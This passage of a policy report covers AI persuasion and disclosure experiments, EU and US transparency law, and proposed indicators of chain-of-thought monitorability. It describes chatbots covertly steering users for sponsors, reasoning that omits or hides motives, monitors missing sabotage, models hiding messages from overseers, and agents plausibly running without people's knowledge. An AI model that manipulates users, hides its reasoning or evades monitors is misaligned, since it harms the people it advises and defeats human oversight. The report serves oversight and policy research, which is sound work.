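| Which books were sponsored (Salvi and colleagues) | Score rose from 18% to 35% | Not reported | Sponsored choices fell from 61% to 56%, not significant |
| AI can be told to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | Not reported | No significant change | Persuasion fell by about 46% |
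| The same, plus the side it would argue (Orchinik and Rand) | Not reported | No significant change | No significant further fall |
| ChatGPT is biased against your party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | More people perceived a bias | Slightly lower | Persuasion fell by 28% |

A label saying that an AI wrote a message gives readers no particular reason to doubt the message's evidence. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the label probably reduced persuasion by no more than about 2 points, if at all, compared with no label. The experiment used a fixed text on an unfamiliar policy and a label that called the AI an expert, so a plainer label might have a different effect. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the label saying a human wrote the message.

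People's opinion of a source is also a poor guide to its influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning it was an AI but were just as willing to use its advice. It also cites an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label to be less persuasive than identical ones with a human label.

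Warnings about motives worked better than labels about authorship, perhaps because the warnings gave people something to look for. Orchinik and Rand's warning roughly halved persuasion without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the model would argue seemed to add nothing, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful difference. Participants read the warning just before a conversation about a single topic, whereas users might soon start to ignore a permanent notice at the bottom of every chat.

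Warnings can also make people reject good information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was told to remain truthful and was correcting people's mistakes. The claim of bias reduced the share of people who fully reversed their mistaken view from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read the claim wrote longer replies and argued more, so it made them more critical, but of a view most economists accept. A useful disclosure would help people reject bad advice more often than good advice, and none of these experiments tested whether disclosures do this.

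The "Sponsored" label helped readers detect the promotion more than it changed their choices. Based on the published standard errors, its true effect could plausibly range from a 12-percentage-point fall in choices of sponsored books to a 1-point rise, so the label may have reduced such choices somewhat. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the label but did not treat the chatbot's arguments as advertising. Readers may also have been happy to choose a sponsored book that sounded good, whereas people in the political experiments had existing opinions to defend.

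People who had seen the labels were also as likely as the others to give up their book after a full explanation of the experiment, so they had apparently learned something from the explanation that the labels did not convey. In the writing experiments, warnings also did not meaningfully reduce the effect of biased suggestions, according to Particle.news.

### The missing test of hidden reasoning

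None of these experiments varied whether people could see the model's reasoning. The studies by Palod and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues showed people the reasoning, but they used questions with right answers and involved no sponsor, so it is unknown whether reading a chain of thought would have protected the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

The disclosure experiments probably overestimate how much disclosure would reduce a model's influence. The experimenters knew the model's aim because they had assigned it, so they could tell participants about it every time, but a chain of thought may leave it out. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions its sponsor in a quarter of conversations, and reading the mention halves the sponsor's influence in those conversations. Even if every customer read the reasoning, the total influence would fall by only an eighth.

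Researchers could test this by repeating the bookshop experiment with four groups. One would see only the answer, and the other three would see a reasoning summary, the raw chain of thought or the sponsor's instruction. Comparing the last two groups would show how much protection people lose when they have to rely on the model to mention its aim. The test would not cover an assistant that learned in training to flatter users, because there would be no instruction for the fourth group to read.

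## What the law already requires companies to reveal

The law requires companies to reveal some things, such as the fact that a machine is answering or the main reasons for refusing a loan. But neither European nor American law expressly entitles a chatbot's users to read its chain of thought. The table covers the EU's AI Act, its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the main American laws.

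| Law | Who must reveal what to whom | In force in December 2026? | Does it reach the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | No disclosure; bans harmful manipulation | Yes | Only as evidence |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Makers of high-risk systems give deployers the means to interpret and oversee them | No, December 2027 at the earliest | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of chatbots tell users that they are dealing with AI | Yes | No |
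| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Developers of general-purpose models document them and report serious incidents to the AI Office | Yes | Partly, through the code of practice |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers explain high-risk decisions to the people affected | Yes, but probably without effect until December 2027 | Main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Developers give the European Commission information and access to models | Yes | Yes, on request |
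| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Companies explain automated decisions to the people affected | Yes | The logic actually applied |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety reports and report incidents to the state | Yes | Hardly |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots tell users that they are dealing with AI | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with reports to New York | No, from 1 January 2027 | Hardly |
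| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No general disclosure; bans deceptive practices | Yes | Only as evidence |

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to identify chatbots as AI unless this is already obvious. The same article requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking content. These rules require companies to disclose that a message comes from an AI, but not what the message is meant to achieve. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, knowing that an AI had written a message did not make it significantly less persuasive.

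### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act is the EU rule closest to covert persuasion. To show that a company has broken it, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
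3. Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI covers an assistant that learned in training to flatter users is debatable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even if nobody intended to manipulate, which fits the words "or the effect". But the word "purposefully" suggests that the ban doesn't apply, since nobody chose the flattery. Recital 29, one of the explanatory passages that guide courts, states only that a company need not have intended the harm. It also exempts common and legitimate advertising that complies with other laws.

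The ban took effect in February 2025 and the rules on fines that August. The Act's main powers of investigation followed only in August 2026. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under it.

### High-risk systems

The EU AI Act's strictest transparency rules cover "high-risk" uses, including hiring, education and credit assessment. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and Recital 72 gives opacity as a reason for the rule. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the systems effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, avoid relying on them too readily and override them. Both articles mainly help deployers, such as banks, rather than the people the systems assess, such as loan applicants.

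Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, moving the starting date for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028.

If a company sells even one unit of a system before the starting date, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. The exemption may be less useful to companies that build on language models, since they often switch to a new model within months, and that might count as a significant change in design.

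Article 86 gives people affected by a high-risk decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not this article, so the right probably won't apply to any decisions until December 2027. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces alongside the article, the right will then also cover decisions in which a person takes part, provided they rest mainly on the system's output. A bank might satisfy it by explaining that a credit score counted most and that the applicant's income was too low, without knowing how the model produced the score.

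### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When a company makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted these words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

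An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive the formula, the data about her, the value assigned to each factor, and the scores that the same rule had produced for other people over a year. The EU court instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

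The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data about them would have changed the result. An applicant might learn, for example, that the lender would have approved the loan if she had not missed a payment. A lender can find this out by changing one fact and running the system again, without understanding how the model works internally. A language model's answers vary, so the lender would need to run it many times.

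The ruling was about a credit score, but the words "actually applied" effectively make faithfulness a legal requirement. A bank could not comply by providing a chain of thought that left out the reason for the decision. Even an accurate chain of thought would probably be too long and confusing to count as a concise explanation. A good explanation of the loan chatbot's decision would mention the bank's instruction if that instruction had affected how the chatbot used the borrower's data.

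CK also wanted to check the explanation, but the court gave her only an indirect way to do so. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country cannot exclude trade secrets from the right altogether, as Austrian law generally did. Under the same procedure, a company could have to show a judge a hidden chain of thought or system prompt.

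The right applies only when there is an automated decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court interpreted that term broadly. A credit score counts as a decision in itself if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

Article 15 might also cover some hidden reasoning even when there is no automated decision, because it gives people access to personal data about them. A line in a chain of thought such as "they're worried about bills" is information about an identifiable borrower. In *Nowak* (2017), the court treated an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers as the candidate's personal data. In *YS* (2014), however, it held that the facts about an applicant in an official's notes on a residence application were personal data, but the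 legal analysis in those notes was not. By analogy, a borrower might obtain the statements about her in a chain of thought but not the rest of the reasoning, and only if she asked while someone still had the text.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Most of the AI Act's rules on chatbots concern the finished product, but developers also have duties for the underlying models. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, including a description of the model's architecture, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Under Article 55, developers of models that pose "systemic risks" must also test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

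The code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. According to the July amendment, the code has limited legal effect and does not create a presumption that a developer has complied with the Act. A developer that does not sign must show compliance another way.

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories to the code's safety chapter must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code defines it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The code emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A signatory might run tests like Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini. The definition fits a political campaign run through a popular chatbot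 much better than it fits one bank's loan advice.

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model. Besides the sample outputs already mentioned, the report must include information relevant to judging whether safety measures work. The code's example is a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. The report must also summarise any new architecture that materially improves a model's efficiency or capabilities.

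Both requirements matter for GPT-6 Astra. The fall in Astra's monitorability belongs in the report because OpenAI relies on monitoring chains of thought as a safety measure. OpenAI might argue that Astra's legibility had hardly changed, since the UK AI Security Institute found its reasoning generally understandable, but the code lists legibility only as an example. The report should also cover any use of recurrent depth that made Astra materially more efficient or capable. In 2025, Pachocki and his co-authors asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and as TNW pointed out, the code requires developers to report it to the AI Office.

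OpenAI publicly described the decline in monitorability in Astra's system card, so the AI Office may have learned little new about it from the report. The report could be more useful on the disputed architecture, but the public may never see that part. The code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### What the Commission can demand

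Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request a model's documentation and any further information it needs to check whether the developer is complying. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself when the documents are insufficient or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. It has been able to enforce these powers with fines since 2 August 2026.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies what this access can include. The European Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model, which investigators need to do for probes and activation patching. It can require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the developer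 can't watch the evaluation.

These are the strongest powers in the table, and the Commission could use them to access a raw chain of thought and the activations behind it. But it needs staff or outside experts who can use such access. Their findings are also largely confidential, so the Commission might order changes to a model based on an evaluation without telling any user how the model had reached an answer.

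The July amendment made the AI Office the sole supervisor under the Act of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The Office can also order these companies to give it access to their systems, explain them and retain relevant data. National authorities supervise most chatbots built on another company's model, including the bank's.

### The United States

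The United States has no general law like the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. That definition excludes steering customers towards expensive loans, and the law doesn't apply to a developer that builds an equally capable model with less computation than the threshold.

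SB 53 comes closest to addressing hidden reasoning in its rules on reporting incidents. A developer must tell the state if a model deceives the developer in order to undermine its controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. The developer might discover the deception by reading a chain of thought, but the law does not require it to read one or to keep the model's reasoning readable. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a company that exaggerated how well its monitors worked.

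New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, but it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

California's SB 243 covers "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Their operators must identify them as AI if a reasonable person might think they are human. The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so it probably does not apply to the bank's chatbot. It may well cover a general assistant that people also use for companionship, but it would not require the operator to disclose any instructions or commercial aims.

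Older laws may matter more to consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decision. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, and it can compel the company to hand over documents during an investigation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit has to give specific reasons. The official commentary on the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so a plausible but false reason would not be enough, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

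Congress has considered several AI bills, including proposals to override state laws, but has not passed a general AI transparency law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself did not repeal any of those laws.

### A lender's chatbot that steers a customer

Suppose the bank lends in both the EU and the United States, and uses the system prompt to instruct its chatbot to favour the five-year loan. The chatbot recommends loan B for its low monthly payment and does not mention total interest. This recommendation costs the borrower about $319.

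Consumer law is the easiest to apply, because a regulator could compare the conversation with the terms of the two loans without any evidence of how the chatbot reached its answer. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from leaving out important information when the omission is likely to change a customer's decision, and the FTC can also pursue misleading omissions. American law also requires the bank to disclose the total finance charge before the borrower signs, so she would see that loan B costs about $1,600 in interest, but not that loan A would cost less.

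If the chatbot had given both totals and then emphasized the monthly payment, the case would be much weaker. These laws do not clearly require the bank to reveal its instruction as long as the chatbot is honest about the loans.

A case under Article 5 would be harder to prove, and the missing reasoning would matter more. The invented chain of thought includes a plan to open with the monthly payment because the borrower is worried about bills. A regulator could quote this as evidence of a manipulative technique. Without the chain of thought, the regulator would have only the answer, which a conscientious adviser might also have given to an anxious customer. Running the chatbot with and without the bank's instruction could show that the instruction changes its recommendations, but biased advice is not necessarily manipulative. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot had impaired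 the borrower's ability to choose.

A regulator would also have to show significant harm. Recital 29 includes harm to financial interests, but $319 may be too little for one person. Article 5 also covers harm to groups, and if 10,000 borrowers each lost $319, the total would be about $3.2 million. It is not yet clear whether a regulator can add up small losses in this way.

The rules on high-risk systems and automated decisions would probably not help this borrower, because a chatbot that only recommends one of two loans is not assessing her creditworthiness, and she makes the final decision. Both sets of rules could apply if the chatbot also decided whether to lend to her or what rate to charge. Her lawyer might argue that hiding loan A from her was an automated decision.

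The evidence would also be split between two companies. The bank has the system prompt, which a consumer authority could obtain as an ordinary business document. The developer has the readable chain of thought, if anyone kept it, while the bank may have only an encrypted copy. The AI Act lets a national authority get information about a model through the AI Office when it cannot finish an investigation without that information, but only for high-risk systems.

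### A general assistant with a slight tilt

Suppose that a developer's own assistant recommends Alder hotels 52% of the time instead of 50%. Users know they are talking to an AI, so the developer has complied with Article 50 and, if it applies, SB 243.

If Alder paid for the extra recommendations, the developer has probably broken advertising law. The EU directive bans undisclosed payment for a higher ranking in search results, and this ban may extend to a chatbot's answer to a search-like question. The FTC treats advertisements as deceptive if consumers cannot recognise that they are advertisements. In both the EU and the US, a contract or an invoice would be good evidence of payment, so no one would need to read the model's reasoning.

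If nobody paid for the assistant to favor Alder hotels and it learned to do so from enthusiastic reviews in its training text, hardly any of these laws apply. A guest who stays at a good Alder hotel has suffered no significant harm, and the assistant has made no automated decision about them. Competing hotels may lose more, but Article 5 would still apply only if the assistant used a manipulative or deceptive technique. General consumer law might apply if the developer had advertised the assistant as impartial.

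A tilt of the same size on a political question could be more serious. If 50 million people asked for advice and the tilt changed the recommendation for two in every hundred, a million people would get different advice. The Commission could then treat the tilt as a possible systemic risk and evaluate the model, though the code's word "strategic" doesn't fit an accidental bias well.

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* explains that anyone in the EU with grounds to think a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the authorities under Article 85. But a user who has received one reasonable recommendation has no such grounds. The AI Office could look for bias itself if it obtained access to the model's weights. None of these laws clearly requires the developer to test ordinary hotel recommendations for bias, or to tell users the results of any such test.

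## What new transparency requirements could demand

A new disclosure rule has to specify who receives the information as well as what it contains, because people differ in what information they can use. If a bank had instructed its chatbot to favour the five-year loan, a borrower could make good use of one sentence telling her so. She could do nothing with the model's activations, though a specialist at a regulator might learn a lot from them.

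### Information for users

A legislature could require every reasoning summary to mention any instruction that changed the answer. If the chain of thought leaves the instruction out, a summariser that works only from the chain of thought cannot mention it, so the provider would have to give the summariser the system prompt too. To check compliance, an inspector could ask a bank's chatbot the same loan question 100 times with the bank's instruction and 100 times without it. If the chatbot recommended loan B 90 times with the instruction and 40 times without it, the instruction accounts for about 50 of the 90 recommendations, and summaries that never mention it are misleading.

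A notice about sponsors would be simpler, because the company already knows who is paying and what it has asked the model to do. The borrower might read "The bank has told this assistant to recommend its five-year loan" next to the recommendation. A general warning that replies may include promotional content would give her much less reason to doubt the recommendation. The rule should also cover commercial influence by any technique, because a rule limited to system prompts would miss a sponsor who paid to alter the model's activations or to choose the questions a shopping assistant asks. In the bookshop experiment, labels helped people detect promotion more than they changed what people chose, so even a clear notice would not protect everyone.

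Users could also have a right to a record that they can contest. The company would keep the conversation, the system prompt, the hidden reasoning and the model version. If a borrower complained, for example, an ombudsman could run her question again without the bank's instruction. Storage would be cheap, since a million chains of thought of 5,000 tokens each would take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the records would contain people's debts and illnesses, and the company would have to protect them until the deadline for complaints had passed.

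### Raw reasoning for deployers

Businesses that use AI for critical purposes could receive the full reasoning, as *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposed. The leading American developers already send their customers an encrypted copy, which the developers could decrypt for an agreed list of uses, such as lending, hiring and medical treatment. Suppose a hospital's chatbot suggests a drug the patient is allergic to. The full reasoning might show that the model overlooked the allergy, or that it took the allergy into account but predicted a mild reaction. The hospital could correct the first fault by changing how it presents patients' records to the model, but the second would require a different model or a stricter check by a doctor.

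The bank's case is different because the bank wrote the instruction that caused the problem. It would learn little from the chain of thought and would not want to show it to the borrower. A rule that gave raw reasoning only to deployers would therefore work best where the deployer and the user want the same thing. For lending, the rule would also have to let an ombudsman or regulator obtain the reasoning.

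### Five indicators for evaluators and regulators

Outside specialists can use more technical information. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions. If one fails, the later ones are of little use. For each condition they propose an indicator that developers would report every quarter or with every new model.

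| Condition | How it can fail | Indicator | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes out complex reasoning because it has to | It reasons in activations instead | Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read the text | It drifts into a private shorthand | Naturalness | Average readability score from 0 to 4 |
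| The text is faithful | It justifies an answer that the model had already settled on | Faithfulness | Scores on several kinds of test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The model's excuses convince the monitor | Detection | Share of harmful acts that the monitor misses |
| Reading the text helps the monitor | Watching actions works just as well | Uplift | Detection from actions alone, reasoning alone and both |

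A language model would measure naturalness by rating how easily a person could follow each text, after researchers had checked its ratings against human ones. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that such a score sets a lower limit on monitorability, because an AI monitor may understand text that a person cannot. The score can give early warning of a decline but would not detect a code hidden in ordinary sentences. Readability is already a practical problem. When OpenAI published extracts of its agents' reasoning in October 2026, it included "plain-language interpretations" beside them.

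The faithfulness indicator combines hint tests, tests that alter the reasoning, and tests that reword it, because each detects a different fault. Developers would run them before and after the later stages of training, so a fall in the scores would suggest that those stages had made the reasoning less faithful.

For detection, developers would also have to explain how the monitor they tested differs from the one they use every day. This would have mattered for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's live monitor caught sabotage less reliably than a specialised one.

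Uplift measures how much the chain of thought adds to a monitor's ability to catch misconduct. If a monitor catches 70% of misconduct from actions alone and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A fall in uplift can mean that the reasoning has become less informative or that monitors have become better at judging actions, so the developer has to publish both detection rates too.

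### How Davies and Bearman chose the indicators

Davies and his original co-author, Oliver Guest, started with 21 possible disclosures and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The table shows some of the disclosures they chose and two they rejected.

| Disclosure | Informative | Method exists | Outsiders can verify it | Easy to collect | Developers likely to agree | Total | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
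| Access to raw reasoning | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 22 | Yes |
| Detection | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 19 | Yes |
| Naturalness | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 18 | Yes |
| Real incidents that monitors missed | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 18 | No |
| Architecture | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 17 | Yes |
| Uplift | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 16 | Yes |
| Training pressure on the reasoning | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | No |

Davies and Bearman compared scores only within each condition, so uplift could be chosen with 16 points while a report of missed incidents was left out with 18. They made an exception for architecture, which scored lower than access to raw reasoning. They included both because a model might keep writing text after much of its reasoning had moved elsewhere.

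About ten other researchers commented on the scores, but Davies assigned them and defined only the values 1 and 5. He and Bearman accept that the rankings are indicative. A more important limitation is that two of the five criteria measure how convenient a disclosure is for developers. Training pressure got the maximum score for informativeness, and they call it the best-documented cause of obfuscated reasoning. It ranked lower overall because developers would be reluctant to reveal it and outsiders could not check it. That ranking makes sense for a voluntary scheme, but a regulator with the power to inspect training records could reasonably put training pressure near the top.

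### What the audit found

Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 against the five indicators. None of the three had disclosed the full set. They gave each company a "full" mark for uplift and a "partial" mark for the other four indicators. A partial mark could mean, for example, that a company had tested only one kind of task or had reported the results in a research paper instead of with the model.

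Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible. The marks support a weaker conclusion, because no company has fully disclosed four of them. Even the uplift figures are hard to compare, since each company uses different tasks and measures. A buyer choosing between two models could not tell from the published figures which was easier to monitor.

They did not prescribe particular tests, partly so that developers could not train models to pass them. But this lets each developer choose the tests on which its model looks best. An outside evaluator could avoid both problems by running the same unpublished tests on every company's models and replacing them regularly. The evaluator would need access to the raw reasoning, which is one reason Davies and Bearman put access first.

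### Precedents for access

Some evaluators have already had such access. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, and the companies gave it non-public information about how they used those models and let it read the models' chains of thought. The companies could decide which confidential evidence appeared in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control.

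Four competing AI companies volunteered to share sensitive material with the evaluator METR for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). The report stated that, except where noted, the companies had not withheld anything important to its conclusions. They also let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without people's knowledge. But because participation was voluntary, a company with more to hide could have refused.

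Outside reviewers can also check a developer's own account. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then updated its review because it expected Anthropic to change the public version. Companies still decide whether to grant such access in the future. Google DeepMind says only that it may share raw reasoning when doing so is proportionate to a particular purpose. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural details highly relevant to assessing risk, but warns that these details could easily leak.

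Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdict. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in a fast release could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had been competent or too friendly to the company. This standard is demanding, since even METR did not publish the prompts or code behind its Hugging Face findings.

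### Architecture and stored records

Developers fear that revealing a model's architecture would help their rivals. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests reporting one number instead: opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without producing an intermediate step that people can read. A hypothetical 100-layer model has a depth of 100, or 400 if it loops through its layers four times.

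A company could report its model's depth as a multiple of a known open-weight model's depth, such as "2.3 times". Outside verifiers could interview the engineers without having to see the design. The engineers would also have a confidential way to tell the verifiers if the company had lied. This figure could have settled how much deeper Astra is than its immediate predecessor.

Redwood's proposal also covers internal models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outsiders would then learn about a worrying design before a company built a product on it. But depth measures only how much unwritten reasoning a design permits. A deep model might use its extra steps to recognise grammar, while a shallower one might still pass secret messages to other agents. Redwood therefore also wants outside experts to try, in experiments, to make models hide their reasoning.

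After a serious incident, investigators need the model as it was at the time as well as the text it produced, but METR had only the text in the Hugging Face case. A rule could require developers to preserve the weights, system prompts, raw reasoning and messages between agents for a fixed period after any reportable incident. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute proposes to develop good practice with the companies, which could later inform formal standards, rather than asking for compulsory rules.

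### Rules about how developers build models

Several proposals go beyond reporting declines in monitorability, because reporting alone does not stop them. Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For instance, if a model's reasoning became harder to monitor during training, the developer could release an earlier version. The recommendations would still let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a model that behaved much better.

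The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers support, repeats the advice on testing and adds two norms. Developers should prefer not to train the chain of thought to "look nice", and they should prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning until interpretability tools can provide as much insight. Both norms apply only "all else equal", which is rarely the case in practice because a company considers a new architecture when it expects the model to be cheaper or better.

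Whether companies would keep to such norms depends partly on the cost. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo compare the developer's cost of keeping a model monitorable with the benefit to society. A voluntary agreement may be enough if the cost is small, but governments may need domestic rules or an international agreement if it is large. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the three explained that they had focused on designs with no written reasoning because activations are so hard to interpret.

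If looped models save as much computing power as the studies Kahn cited suggest, a developer that kept to an ordinary design would need two to ten times as much for the same performance. The studies may not apply to the largest models, but few companies would choose to spend even twice as much on computing power if a rival did not.

Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend steps they consider worthwhile whatever the cost turns out to be. Developers would publish monitorability tests, governments would prepare ways to verify compliance, and researchers would look for ways to monitor new designs in case the old ones disappear. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan made a stronger proposal in a September 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, a developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. This would put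 the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence.

### What each requirement would reveal

A model may recommend Alder hotels because a travel company secretly instructed it to, or because it learned to favor Alder from its training text. The answers can be the same in either case, and few transparency requirements would expose both causes.

| Requirement | Recipient | Opacity it addresses | Would it expose a hidden sponsor? | Would it expose a tilt learned in training? |
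|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of sponsors and commercial instructions | User | Withheld instructions | Yes | No |
| Reasoning summary that must mention influential instructions | User | Withheld reasoning, and readers without specialist skill | Yes | No |
| Record the user can contest | User, through an ombudsman | Withheld or unfaithful reasoning | Yes | Rarely, from one case |
| Raw chain of thought | Deployer, evaluator or regulator | Withheld reasoning | If the model writes about it | Rarely |
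| Faithfulness scores | Public | Unfaithful reasoning | No, but they show how often the text leaves things out | No |
| Architecture details | Evaluator or regulator | Unwritten reasoning, but only how much is possible | No | No |
| Activations | Evaluator or regulator | Unwritten reasoning | Probably | Sometimes |
| Limits on architectures | Nobody | Growth of unwritten reasoning | No | No |
| Results of tests that swap hotel names | Public or regulator | None, since they measure only behaviour | The tilt, but not who paid for it | Yes, with enough trials |

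In the last test, the regulator writes two descriptions of similar hotels, gives the name Alder to one of them at random and asks the assistant to choose. If the name has no effect, the assistant will pick Alder half the time, so the regulator doesn't need an untilted assistant for comparison. To detect a share of 52% with the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, it needs about

*n = 7.84 × 0.25 / (0.52 − 0.50)² = 4,900*

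conversations, a quarter of the 19,600 required to compare two versions of the assistant. The test has to include several rival names, because a preference for Alder over one unpopular chain might say more about the other chain. It still would not explain the preference, but a developer could correct a measured tilt without a full explanation and then repeat the test.

### Seeing without understanding or power

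Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that transparency is a poor substitute for accountability. People may see inside a system without understanding it. Even if they do understand it, they may have no power to change it, and disclosure can then leave them to protect themselves. A company can also hide something important by releasing so much material that nobody finds it.

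All of this applies to chatbots. Even the specialists who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had more reasoning to review than they could read themselves. A borrower with only one willing lender gains little from learning that the lender's chatbot is biased. The objection is strongest against publishing raw reasoning, and weaker against a short sponsorship notice for a guest who can book elsewhere. It is also a reason to attach a remedy to each disclosure, such as a right to a new assessment by a person, or a power for regulators to suspend the chatbot.

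Ananny and Crawford also recommended looking at how the parts of a system, including its people and institutions, work together. In the loan example, the important fact is a decision at the bank, and even a perfect account of the network's computation would not show why the bank wanted to sell five-year loans.

### Copying, leaks and reasoning written for an audience

If anyone can read every chain of thought, copying by rivals and leaks of dangerous details are serious problems. They are much less serious if an ombudsman reads only the chain of thought behind one disputed loan decision, or if an evaluator reads many on the developer's premises. Davies and Bearman therefore limit access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders.

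The objection that developers would train public reasoning to look respectable is harder to answer. Because of this risk, Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation for or against showing reasoning to users. Even indirect exposure could distort the reasoning, since a model may learn which thoughts to leave out if the people who rate its answers can see them. For similar reasons, the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend public disclosure, although its members also have a commercial interest in secrecy.

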